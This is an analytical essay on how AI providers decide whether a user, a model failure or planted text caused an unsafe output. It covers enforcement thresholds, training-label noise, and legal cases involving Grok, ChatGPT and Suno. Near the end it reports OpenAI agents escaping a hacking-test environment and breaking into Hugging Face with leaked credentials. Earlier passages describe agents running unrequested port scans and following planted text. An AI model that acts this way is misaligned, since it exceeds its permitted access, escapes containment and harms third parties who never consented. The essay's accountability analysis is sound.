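minimize Σₑ Abuse(*e*, *aₑ*), subject to Σₑ Cost(*e*, *aₑ*) ≤ *K*

where *K* is a limit on the total cost, which includes harm to honest users and the staff needed for appeals. Software predicts how much abuse and how much cost each action would lead to. It also keeps trying different actions, because attackers adapt and old predictions go out of date.

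Wilson and colleagues tested their system for two weeks each on Instagram and Facebook against *scraping*, the automated copying of data from a site. Compared with hand-written rules based on classifier scores, it reduced the volume of abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook, with no measured harm to honest users. They attribute the difference to how mature the competing systems were on each network.

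To do a similar calculation for the port scan, we need a harm score for each combination of action and cause. The scores below are invented, and the percentages at the top are the chance that the user sought the scan. The 67% is the malicious share of flags in the earlier base-rate example once there are no false alarms.

| Action | Cost if the user sought the scan | Cost if the user did not | Expected cost at 40% | At 67% | At 95% |
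|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 6 | 28 | 42 | 57 |
| Block scans of outside machines and ask the user | 15 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 14 |
| Suspend the account during a review | 8 | 15 | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Ban the user | 4 | 50 | 32 | 19 | 6 |

With these values, blocking the scans is best up to a 65% chance that the user is to blame, suspension is best from there to about 90%, and a ban is best only above that. A provider that could only ban users or do nothing would start banning at 44%, when more than half of the users with that chance of being to blame would be innocent. Blocking and suspension spare most of these innocent users a ban while still stopping the scans.

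Blocking the scans also works whether they come from an attacker, a faulty agent or an agent following planted text, so the provider can do it at once and investigate the cause afterward. Only measures against the user have to wait until the provider knows whether the user is responsible. Doing nothing carries a loss of 6 even when the user is innocent, because a faulty agent may go on to scan somebody else's machine.

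The method is weaker when one person has a lot at stake. A scraper who gets through does a small amount of damage that Meta can count, and an honest user who has to solve an extra puzzle loses a few seconds. But a developer who loses a client along with an account may disappear from the provider's data. Wilson and colleagues give an example of how much depends on measurement. On the mobile web version, they saw signs that the system was acting against too many people. The system gave no weight to that harm until they added a new user metric, which led to a 68% fall in the number who left.

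The provider also decides how much weight each kind of error gets, and it has an interest in choosing weights that favor itself. If it counts the harm to an innocent customer as one canceled subscription, the table will favor many more bans. There is also a moral objection, because even a ban with the lowest average loss tells a particular person that they did something wrong. A fair rule would use the calculation for measures that only contain the risk, and would require evidence about the user before any sanction that assigns blame. A system also should not experiment with permanent bans to see what happens, as it can with puzzles.

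### Tumbler Ridge

Providers also face pressure in the opposite direction. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) lists the victims as the shooter's mother and half-brother, who died at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. The shooter then died, apparently by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 more people were injured.

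OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) writes that an automated system detected the account and that human reviewers then considered a ban and a referral to the police. They decided against a referral because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the police.

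Nobody accuses OpenAI of blaming the wrong person in this case. Its system found the right account, people reviewed it, and the company imposed the heaviest sanction it normally uses. That sanction did nothing about the danger outside ChatGPT, and it didn't permanently stop the shooter from using the product. After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for detecting repeat offenders had missed.

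OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referrals. A user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time before the company can treat a threat as imminent, and mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new rules. She also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence. The minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would also apply the new standards to old cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

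The weighing of harms explains why the threshold for a referral should be lower than the threshold for a ban over a port scan. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *b* the harm that a referral would prevent on average if it is, and *c* the harm that it does to an innocent person. A referral is worthwhile if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which means

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* is a thousand times *c*, the threshold is about 0.1%. That ratio may be fair if a correct report saves lives and a mistaken one leads only to an awkward conversation with an officer, although *b* is smaller if the police can do little with the information. But at that threshold, up to 999 innocent people could come to the attention of the police for each real threat. Some of them would face something far worse than an awkward conversation, because armed officers may arrive at the home of someone in a mental health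 crisis. People who fear being reported may also stop talking about violent thoughts, including to a model that might have directed them to help.

OpenAI acknowledges that people write about violence for many reasons, such as fiction, history or fear after an attack in the news. Its reviewers are supposed to read a flagged message in context before they act. When the cause is uncertain, the company could also tell the police which violent passages the user wrote and which came from the model. An officer who sees only a summary of "a conversation about shooting classmates" can't know whether the model introduced the subject.

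Companies are largely setting these thresholds for themselves. The Canadian law clinic CIPPIC argued in 2026 that lawmakers' proposals to restrict access to chatbots leave a gap because they don't specify what a company must do when it detects alarming behavior. OpenAI's transparency page shows how many government data requests the company receives, but not how many warnings about violence it sends to the police, so outsiders can't see how many people the looser criteria affect.

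The case has also raised questions about the model. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the attorney general, the company would not give the province the conversations. Days later, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) described an article alleging that ChatGPT had given the shooter a vivid account of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. If that is accurate, the model may have produced unsafe outputs for a user who was also dangerous, and banning the account would not have fixed the model.

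## What does wrong blame do to the data that later systems learn from?

A wrongful ban affects one account, but the flagged conversation can also become training data. Anthropic lists user inputs and outputs "flagged for violating our Usage Policy" among its sources for training models. It also says on a help page that it may use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations. Under an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company used content flagged as only "potentially violating" the rules to train both safety classifiers and "internal generative models". Anthropic does not say whether anyone checks who caused an unsafe output before it trains on the conversation.

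### How one wrong label spreads

Suppose the provider blames the website owner for the port scan. The mistake could spread in four steps:

1. The provider stores the whole conversation as an example of cyber abuse.
2. Engineers train a new classifier on such examples. If agents often run stray scans during migrations, many of the examples begin with a request to move a website, and the classifier learns to treat that request as a warning sign.
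3. The classifier flags other people who ask for migrations, including those whose agents never scan anything. A misattribution has now led to false alarms.
4. The provider stores the new flags as further examples, so the next classifier sees even more evidence against migrations.

Anthropic's documents support the first step and the start of the second, since the company has trained safety classifiers on flagged content. None of the providers discussed here has published data showing whether a classifier learns the wrong pattern from such examples or whether its flags become new labels. Careful human review could prevent both problems.

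Wrong labels in training data are called *label noise*, and a classifier can tolerate a lot of it if the errors are spread evenly. Let *q*(*x*) be the share of requests of type *x* that come from malicious users. Let *m* be the share of malicious conversations that the provider fails to label as abuse, and *f*(*x*) the share of innocent ones that it labels as abuse by mistake. The share of these requests that end up with an abuse label is

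*L*(*x*) = (1 − *m*) *q*(*x*) + *f*(*x*) [1 − *q*(*x*)]

If innocent conversations are mislabeled as abuse at the same low rate for every type of request, the more suspicious types still get more abuse labels, and the classifier ranks them in the right order. The ranking can go wrong when that rate depends on the type of request. Suppose the provider labels a fifth of malicious conversations as abuse, along with every innocent conversation in which the model fails. If one migration in 1,000 comes from a malicious user and the agent runs a stray scan in one innocent migration in 50, about 2% of migrations get an abuse label. If one bulk email request in 100 comes from a malicious user and the model fails in one innocent conversation in 10,000, about 0.2% of those requests get the label. The classifier would then rate migrations about ten times as suspicious as bulk emails, although they are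 a tenth as likely to come from a malicious user.

### How noisy real labels are

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied sexualized images of real people that X users obtained from Grok, xAI's model. They used another model to search 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. It flagged 2,643 in which the user had apparently asked for such a picture and Grok had complied. A human annotator checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 58%. Without that check, the researchers would have put the rate at 5.3% instead of about 3%, and about two in five of the flagged examples would have been wrong for anyone training a classifier on them. The human labels are also uncertain, since three annotators who labeled the same 200 conversations sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a real person or counted as intimate.

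The model rarely missed a real case, so its errors were mostly false alarms. Published datasets also contain doubtful labels. Ferrao and colleagues' annotators disagreed with more than a quarter of the existing labels on difficult prompts, mostly on adversarial ones, which are worded to get past a model's safeguards. Which examples are flagged also depends on the classifier. In one test in *Beyond Unsafe Detection*, two guard models flagged 1,700 conversations between them but agreed on only 255. If two providers each trained on a different guard's flags, they would learn from largely different examples.

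None of these figures measures misattribution, since the labels record whether something was harmful, not who caused it. Some labels also mix different causes. In the collection that Mishra and colleagues assembled from existing datasets, 3,178 prompts are marked "malicious". The label means a harmful instruction for 520 of them and a prompt injection for the other 2,658, a difference the researchers note. A classifier can't learn from that label alone to distinguish an abusive user from a user whose agent has read planted text.

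Errors also pass from one dataset to the next. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained on WildGuard's labels "directly without modification". For each prompt labeled unsafe, the researchers also had GPT-4.1 choose a category of harm and a jailbreak strategy, so a single wrong label could produce two more. The dataset in *Aegis2.0* (2025) originally had one label per dialogue. Its makers later added response labels by having three language models vote, and chose the models and instructions partly by how well the results matched WildGuard's. Any mistakes that WildGuard makes consistently could therefore affect this dataset too.

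### Two groups with the same intentions

In an illustrative example, customer group A has well-configured servers and group B has badly configured ones. In both groups, 0.1% of conversations are malicious, and 20% of those end in an unsafe output. The only rate that differs is how often the model fails on innocent requests, which is 0.01% for A and 0.05% for B.

| Per million conversations | Group A | Group B |
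|---|---|---|
| Malicious conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Unsafe outputs that users sought | 200 | 200 |
| Unsafe outputs from model failures | about 100 | about 500 |
| All unsafe outputs | about 300 | about 700 |
| Share that users sought | 67% | 29% |

If the provider blames users for every unsafe output, group B looks 2.3 times as abusive as group A, although members of both groups want the same things. The provider might then treat B more strictly, when it should treat B more leniently because an unsafe output in B is much weaker evidence against the user than one in A.

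The false impression can outlast the defect because of *selective labeling*, in which earlier judgments determine which cases get labeled. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields where researchers have found this problem. *Venire* (2024), which presents a system for sending difficult moderation cases to a panel, describes how the problem arises when volunteer moderators choose which cases to decide.

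Suppose engineers repair the model so that it never fails on innocent requests. Both groups now produce 200 unsafe outputs per million conversations. The provider can review a million conversations and divides them according to past labels, 300,000 from A and 700,000 from B. Reviewers find 60 unsafe outputs in A and 140 in B. Group B still looks 2.3 times as abusive as A, and the provider will divide the next reviews the same way.

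*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and Neville, 2017) proves that a similar loop can occur when software decides where to send police officers. Officers discover crimes where the software sends them, and those discoveries lead the software to send them back, whatever the true crime rate. Reports from the public weaken the loop but don't remove it. Changing the data that goes into the software removes the loop and lets the software learn the true rate.

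In the example, the provider could divide unsafe outputs by conversations reviewed, which gives 0.02% for both groups. That corrects only for the uneven reviews. Before the repair, group B did have more unsafe outputs per conversation, and the provider could not have judged the group fairly without knowing what caused them.

### Do models fail some people more often?

The best evidence of unequal failure rates concerns pictures of women, which were also the most noticeable problem in the early version of DALL·E 3. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested *reward models*, which score pictures so that developers can steer an image generator toward better ones. The prompts were ordinary, such as "a photo of a Black female holding a cellphone". When the researchers adjusted the generators' starting noise to raise scores from a reward model called PickScore,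 the share of pictures classified as sexual rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of visible skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women, so the gap does not depend only on the classifier for sexual content. These were small open generators, and developers of commercial products may tune theirs differently.

In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that, for two versions of the Stable Diffusion generator, a standard detector flagged pictures of women as sexual more often than pictures of men. They caution that such detectors may themselves be biased against pictures of women. Whether the generator or the detector is at fault, a customer who makes ordinary portraits of women gets more flags.

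*Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found a different pattern. Its human raters judged pictures of women from neutral prompts to be less sexual than the others, while negatively worded prompts led to more sexual pictures regardless of the person's gender. The gap seems to vary with the model, the prompt and the judge, so a provider would have to measure it for its own product.

Some users also sexualize women deliberately. In the Grok study, 80.9% of the people targeted appeared feminine. So a provider that sees many flagged pictures of women can't tell from that pattern alone whether its users or its model caused it.

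Moderation can also wrongly flag some groups more often than others. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) warns that automated systems may mistake regional dress or everyday slang for a violation. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) cites research on the wrongful removal of posts about disability. If a provider reuses such flags as labels, its next classifier may learn the same bias.

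### Defects counted as abuse

Blaming users for model failures also hides the failures from the people who could fix them. In group B, banning every malicious user would prevent 200 unsafe outputs per million conversations, and repairing the model would prevent 500. If the provider files all 700 as abuse, its engineers have no record of a defect. A new classifier that blocks migrations might even seem to solve the problem, because it would reduce the number of scans without fixing the agent.

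The wrong label could also affect how engineers train the model itself. Given an example marked as abuse, they might teach the agent to refuse migrations instead of to leave strangers' machines alone.

Wrong blame also inflates abuse statistics. Across two million conversations, half from each group, the provider would report about 1,000 cases of abuse when only 400 were real.

Reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) show how badly a statistic without causes can mislead. The center received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives this breakdown, in rounded numbers:

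| What the reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, with no information the center could act on | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it from an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users who used AI on an abuse file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
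| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to know how AI was involved | 133,000 |

According to NCMEC, the Amazon reports concerned possible abuse material in AI training datasets, not users' actions. But the reporting form had only one checkbox for both, labeled "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn recounts in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the press and the sponsors of a Senate bill took the figures for early 2025 as proof of a flood of AI-generated images. The misunderstanding lasted six months, until Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. Amazon also said that its scans had produced a high percentage of false positives. Pfefferkorn asked NCMEC to add more specific options to the form. NCMEC replied that it was working on them, but that the quality of reports would still depend on the information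 companies chose to give.

### Tests counted as accidents

The opposite error is to record an unsafe output as spontaneous when somebody provoked it on purpose. Suppose a model fails in 1,000 of 10 million innocent conversations, and 50 testers each provoke 100 unsafe outputs. If the provider counts them all as spontaneous, the failure rate looks six times as high as it is. Providers could ask testers to register their accounts, but outside testers often want to see what an ordinary customer would get.

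Some tests are hard to classify. In a 2025 Verge article archived in the AI Incident Database, Jess Weatherbed described testing Grok's video generator. She asked for a picture of "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and turned it into a video with a preset called "spicy". The video showed the singer topless. Firstpost quotes Weatherbed as saying that she never told the software to remove any clothing. It also reports that Gizmodo got explicit videos of famous women but not of men. Weatherbed contributed to the result by picking a setting whose name suggests sexual content, but she had not asked for nudity, and xAI had decided what the setting would do. An accurate record would name both her choice of preset and xAI's design as causes.

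### What better labels would look like

Providers could avoid many of these errors by labeling the request, the response and the cause separately. Fontana and colleagues labeled the request and Grok's compliance separately, which kept sexualized pictures nobody had asked for out of their count of abuse. There is also some evidence that training on response labels improves classifiers. Mishra and colleagues retrained the guard model Llama Guard 3 on labels for what each response did, and the share of its flags that were correct rose from 17% to 75%. Part of that gain probably came from learning the researchers' definition of harm.

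The cause label would then determine how the provider uses each example.

| Cause | Train the request classifier to treat the request as | Train the output classifier to treat the output as | Who else needs the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user sought it | Harmful | Unsafe | The abuse team |
| The model failed | Harmless | Unsafe | The engineers who train the model |
| Third-party text | Harmless, with the planted text marked as an injection | Unsafe | The security team |
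| Undetermined | Leave it out | Unsafe | Investigators, if the case is serious |

The cause is the hardest of the three to label automatically. The language models tested in *Beyond Unsafe Detection* nearly always blamed the user, so their labels would bring back the bias that the cause label is meant to remove. A provider could instead have people investigate a random sample of flagged conversations, rerunning them where needed. About 200 conversations from each group would be enough to detect the difference between 67% and 29% in the example, if the investigators could establish the cause in most of them.

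They won't always manage it, which is why the "undetermined" label matters. *DT-Guard* (2026) does something similar for harmfulness, marking an example as "Borderline" when repeated votes on it are split. Ferrao and colleagues let their annotators mark a prompt as uncertain, but then reduced the answers to "safe" or "harmful" for training. Split votes are useful but can't catch every doubtful case, because several models may all wrongly blame the user. An "undetermined" label also improves statistics. If the provider knows that users sought 150 of group B's 700 unsafe outputs, that the model caused 250, and that the other 300 are unclear, it can report between 150 and 450 cases of abuse, a range that includes the true figure of 200.

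Random audits of unflagged traffic address selective labeling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that compares different kinds of content using one unbiased sample. The system labels the sample with a separate model from the ones that enforce the rules, so enforcement errors don't automatically become measurement errors.

Unsafe outputs are so rare that a purely random audit has to be large. To have a good chance of telling 0.03% from 0.07%, the provider would need about 50,000 conversations from each group. It can save work by sampling suspicious conversations more often and weighting the results. If it reads one in 100 of the suspicious conversations and one in 10,000 of the rest, each unsafe output it finds counts as 100 or 10,000. Audits also intrude on the privacy of users, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

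After a successful appeal, the provider should withdraw the label and any labels derived from it. The video platform in *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* feeds labels corrected on appeal back into training. Anthropic does not say whether it does the same. Under its older policy, it separated flagged content from the user's identity before training but could reconnect the two to enforce its rules, so it could presumably have reconnected them to correct a label.

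Appeals alone would correct only a small share of the wrong labels. If a tenth of the 500 wrongly blamed users in group B appeal and reviewers grant half of those appeals, the provider corrects 25 labels and leaves 475 wrong. It could correct many more by searching its records, after each successful appeal, for other conversations in which the model failed in the same way.

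## Who answers for the output?

Once the provider has corrected the label on the website migration, everyone may agree that the agent ran the scan unasked. The owner of the scanned machine will still want to know who will explain the scan and who will pay for any damage. The user typed the request, the developer trained the model, and the hosting company gave it tools and instructions, so each can blame the other two.

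### Four answers

People who hold the user responsible argue that the user had a choice. Someone who asks for a phishing email knows what it is for and could have decided not to ask, while the provider sees only the words. Few people would blame the maker of a word processor for a blackmail letter written with it. A provider that had to answer for every request would also read more of its customers' conversations and refuse more harmless work. These are good arguments when the user sought the unsafe output, but the website owner never chose the scan.

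The developer decides what the model learns from, what it refuses and when it is ready for release. It also sees failures across thousands of customers. Economists who study accident law argue that a loss should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose one in 50 migrations ends in a stray scan that costs its victim $200. The expected loss is $4 per migration, or $200,000 over 50,000 migrations. Users could prevent the scans by checking every command, but they won't spend $10 of their time per migration to avoid owing $4, so making them pay would prevent nothing. If the developer can fix the model for $100,000, it will do so to avoid owing $200,000. By the same reasoning, a malicious user should bear the loss, because that user can prevent the harm simply by not asking.

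Operators know the setting in which a model is used better than its developer does. The hosting company told its agent to check every linked machine, and the company could have blocked outgoing scans. But a small company may be unable to test the model it builds on, so it seems fairer to hold it responsible for the instructions and permissions it chose than for everything the model does.

Shared responsibility fits most cases best, since an output depends on both the request and the model. Proof that a user wanted something harmful doesn't show that the model should have supplied it. Sharing responsibility works better if each party has a definite job, because otherwise everyone may wait for somebody else to act. After the migration, the developer would fix the model, the hosting company would withdraw its instruction, and the user would tell the owner of the scanned machine what had happened.

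### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident in an automated system tends to fall on a person who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error, although the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and its designers had left out the indicator.

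The website owner fits this description well. The owner knew even less than the operators, because there may have been nothing on the screen to show that the address belonged to a stranger. Nobody had trained the owner to supervise an agent either. If the provider closes the account, it will seem to have removed a bad customer, and nobody will ask about the model.

The idea fits much less well when a person asks an image generator to undress a stranger, since that person made the decisive choice. But Elish also says that her operators' actions plainly contributed to the accident. She objects that the attention they received hid what managers and designers had done. So a company's focus on a user can mislead the public even when that user deserves blame.

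Approval buttons could create more crumple zones, where users take the blame for failures they had little control over. Many coding agents ask before they run a command, but a user who approves "make clean && make" may have no idea what the build file will delete. If something goes wrong, the log will show that the user consented. A provider that adds these buttons gives users formal control, but it should also tell them what the command would do. Otherwise, the buttons will mainly shift blame to users.

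### X, xAI and the "bad actors"

Around December 29, 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could use xAI's model Grok to edit pictures posted on the platform. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in the next 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

*X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* reproduces a January 3 statement in which X's safety team said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This comparison leaves out Grok's role. An uploader supplies a finished picture, whereas these users supplied a photograph and a sentence, and Grok produced the picture from them. A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) also found it unclear whether X had taken action against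 any users.

X soon changed the product as well. Around January 9 it limited image generation to paying users, and on January 14 it announced technical limits on editing pictures of real people. These changes suggest that punishing users was not enough.

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online abuse, then took the argument about responsibility to court in Amsterdam, suing xAI and two X companies. According to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026), xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users did. This argument has some merit, because requiring perfect safeguards would rule out every public image generator. Robbert Hoving, the director of Offlimits, replied that "the burden is on the company".

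In the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the judge noted a conflict between the companies' claims that Grok could no longer produce child abuse material and that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. On March 6, their lawyers "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok allowed sexual images of real people without consent. On March 9, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a sexualized video, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed.

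The judge granted the bans Offlimits requested, backed by penalty payments. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* explains that the court considered xAI the right party to prevent the images because it controls what Grok can do, whether or not users are also liable. The court could therefore order a fix without first dividing the blame between xAI and its users.

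American states have since joined in. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23 under their consumer protection laws. Virginia's attorney general argues that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". His complaint cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent". That is a reasonable default for most questions, since most users are innocent, but a poor one for requests to undress people in photographs, because every mistake harms the person in the picture. If the allegation is right, the company blamed users for misuse after telling its model to trust them.

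xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it acts against accounts and notifies the police. A week later, MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported another suit, which names Musk personally and alleges that warnings from staff went unheeded.

The European regulators have yet to decide. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) remained open in October, when the British regulator narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content. According to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission's investigation, which began in January, was also unresolved on December 3.

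### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleges defective design and failure to warn under both negligence and strict product liability. Only the negligence claims require proof that OpenAI was careless.

In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* reports that the company filed the answer in San Francisco. To the extent that there was a cause, OpenAI blames "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", according to Futurism, which quotes the filing. TechSpot reports that OpenAI relied on its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice on self-harm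 and tell them not to treat the model's output as their only source of truth. OpenAI also says the complaint quotes the conversations selectively.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes Adam's parents, who call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." They say OpenAI's own monitoring flagged more than 200 instances of Adam mentioning suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

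If the first number is right, "unforeseeable" is hard to defend, because OpenAI's software had repeatedly detected the danger. The second number is harder to interpret, because a reply that mentions suicide may be urging someone to call a crisis line. A court would have to read what ChatGPT wrote each time and check who had raised the subject.

A user's breach of the terms of service is weak evidence about cause. It might justify closing the account, but it doesn't show that the model responded safely. A rule against asking about self-harm applies mainly to people in danger, who may be least able to protect themselves by following it. Elish's idea fits this case much better than it fits the users who had Grok undress strangers. When OpenAI's answer was reported in November 2025, no court had ruled on the defense.

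### When does a prompt provoke an output?

A regional court in Munich examined whether the prompt or the model determines an output in a copyright case. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT questions such as "What are the lyrics of this song?" with web search switched off, and the model had reproduced large parts of the lyrics. Euronews (2025) reports that OpenAI argued users were responsible because the model writes no lyrics until somebody asks.

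The court rejected this in November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), it applied *Tatherrschaft*, a German criminal law concept meaning control over the act. OpenAI had chosen the training data, trained the models and designed their architecture, and the models had memorized the songs. The prompts were simple and supplied none of the words in the output. The court concluded that the models had largely determined the output and that OpenAI was responsible. Förster (2026), a law professor, describes the user's part as merely triggering the copy.

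The court distinguished OpenAI, which had shaped the content of its models, from the operators of online radio recorders and sales platforms. The user of an online radio recorder counts as the maker of the copy, and a sales platform doesn't write its sellers' offers.

The court left room for the opposite result, saying that control could pass to the user if the user "provokes" the output. It saw no provocation in a plain question about a song. However, GEMA's lawyers had put some of the questions to custom assistants instructed that they knew all lyrics and could reproduce them in full. An appeal court might give that more weight. The ruling isn't final, as the official entry lists an appeal at Munich's higher regional court with no date for a decision.

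The same court went further on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in the full original lyrics of six songs, along with each title and a style, but no melody, harmony or rhythm (LG München I, 2026). The court still ordered Suno to stop reproducing and publishing adaptations of the songs in its outputs, and held it liable for damages. GEMA had argued that lyrics leave a composer plenty of freedom, so the familiar melody must have come from the model.

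GEMA had entered the same prompt 176 times for one of the songs, and a single match from that many attempts is weak evidence of how often the model copies. GEMA says that its other attempts also produced infringing songs, and that it picked the clearest example of each song for the court. The share of attempts that infringed, along with a test using changed lyrics, would have been more useful for deciding whether the prompt or the model was responsible.

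The provocation test resembles the rerun comparison that a provider could make after a flag. But a copyright holder can get a court order without showing that anyone meant harm, so these rulings don't establish when a provider may treat a user as an abuser.

### Traced from the victim's side

In all these cases, everyone knew which model had produced the output. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, did not know this at first when it was attacked. On July 16, 2026, it disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's agents, and no user had asked for it. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards off. The agents had escaped their isolated test environment and were looking for material that would help them solve the test.

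The OpenAI technical report on the incident shows how the two companies made the connection:

1. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its own data.
2. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to unexpected behavior by models in a hacking test. Nothing yet linked this to Hugging Face.
3. On July 20, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in.
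4. Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server, and the same outside account, had also appeared in its own investigation.

OpenAI says the matching credentials made a link possible. The server name and the shared account made the link much more convincing, because they came from the victim's records. OpenAI disclosed its part the next day. Hugging Face had seen the attack but could not inspect the models' sessions, while OpenAI had the sessions but at first didn't know they concerned Hugging Face.

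The agents had also used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. A reviewer who looked only at sign-ins could have blamed those users. If the agents had been working for an OpenAI customer, the server name would have pointed to the customer, who would then have needed OpenAI's help to show that the model had acted without being asked.

One of the early warnings resembled the flag in the website migration. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a port scan of many machines) inside its research network. Staff correctly traced it to the model, which was undergoing a hacking test, but they underestimated the danger and advised that the test need not stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

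### What the law asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspends a user's account to explain what facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. Online platforms must also offer an appeal that people help decide, and must cooperate with outside dispute bodies. The Act defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which includes X but probably not a private chat or a coding session.

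The duty to give reasons covers action against information "provided by" the user, a phrase that fits a model's output badly. The website owner could argue that the provider treated the scan as the owner's own content and must therefore give reasons. The provider could reply that it acted against conduct, which the rule doesn't mention. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* describes a related gap in EU law, which regulates platforms under one act and AI systems under another, although an output depends on both the user's prompt and the model.

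Data protection law may help more. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such decisions under a contract, the person can demand human review and contest the result. Losing an account that holds years of work could well count as significant, though one blocked reply probably would not. Providers can't easily avoid the rule by having someone click "confirm". In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court applied it to drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, because the human review had been little more than symbolic.

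The regulation also lets people request a copy of their personal data, which could include the flagged session. That might be the website owner's best way to get the missing configuration file. But the regulation protects individuals, so a company that loses its account can't rely on it in the same way.

American incident-reporting laws depend mainly on how serious the harm or risk is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The definition covers expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, which probably involves a malicious user, and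 a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which may not involve one.

A company's duty to report an incident does not depend on whether a malicious user was involved. But the company's judgment about the cause can still determine whether it files a report. It can report a loss of control only if it recognizes that the model acted on its own, and if it wrongly blames a user, it may conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

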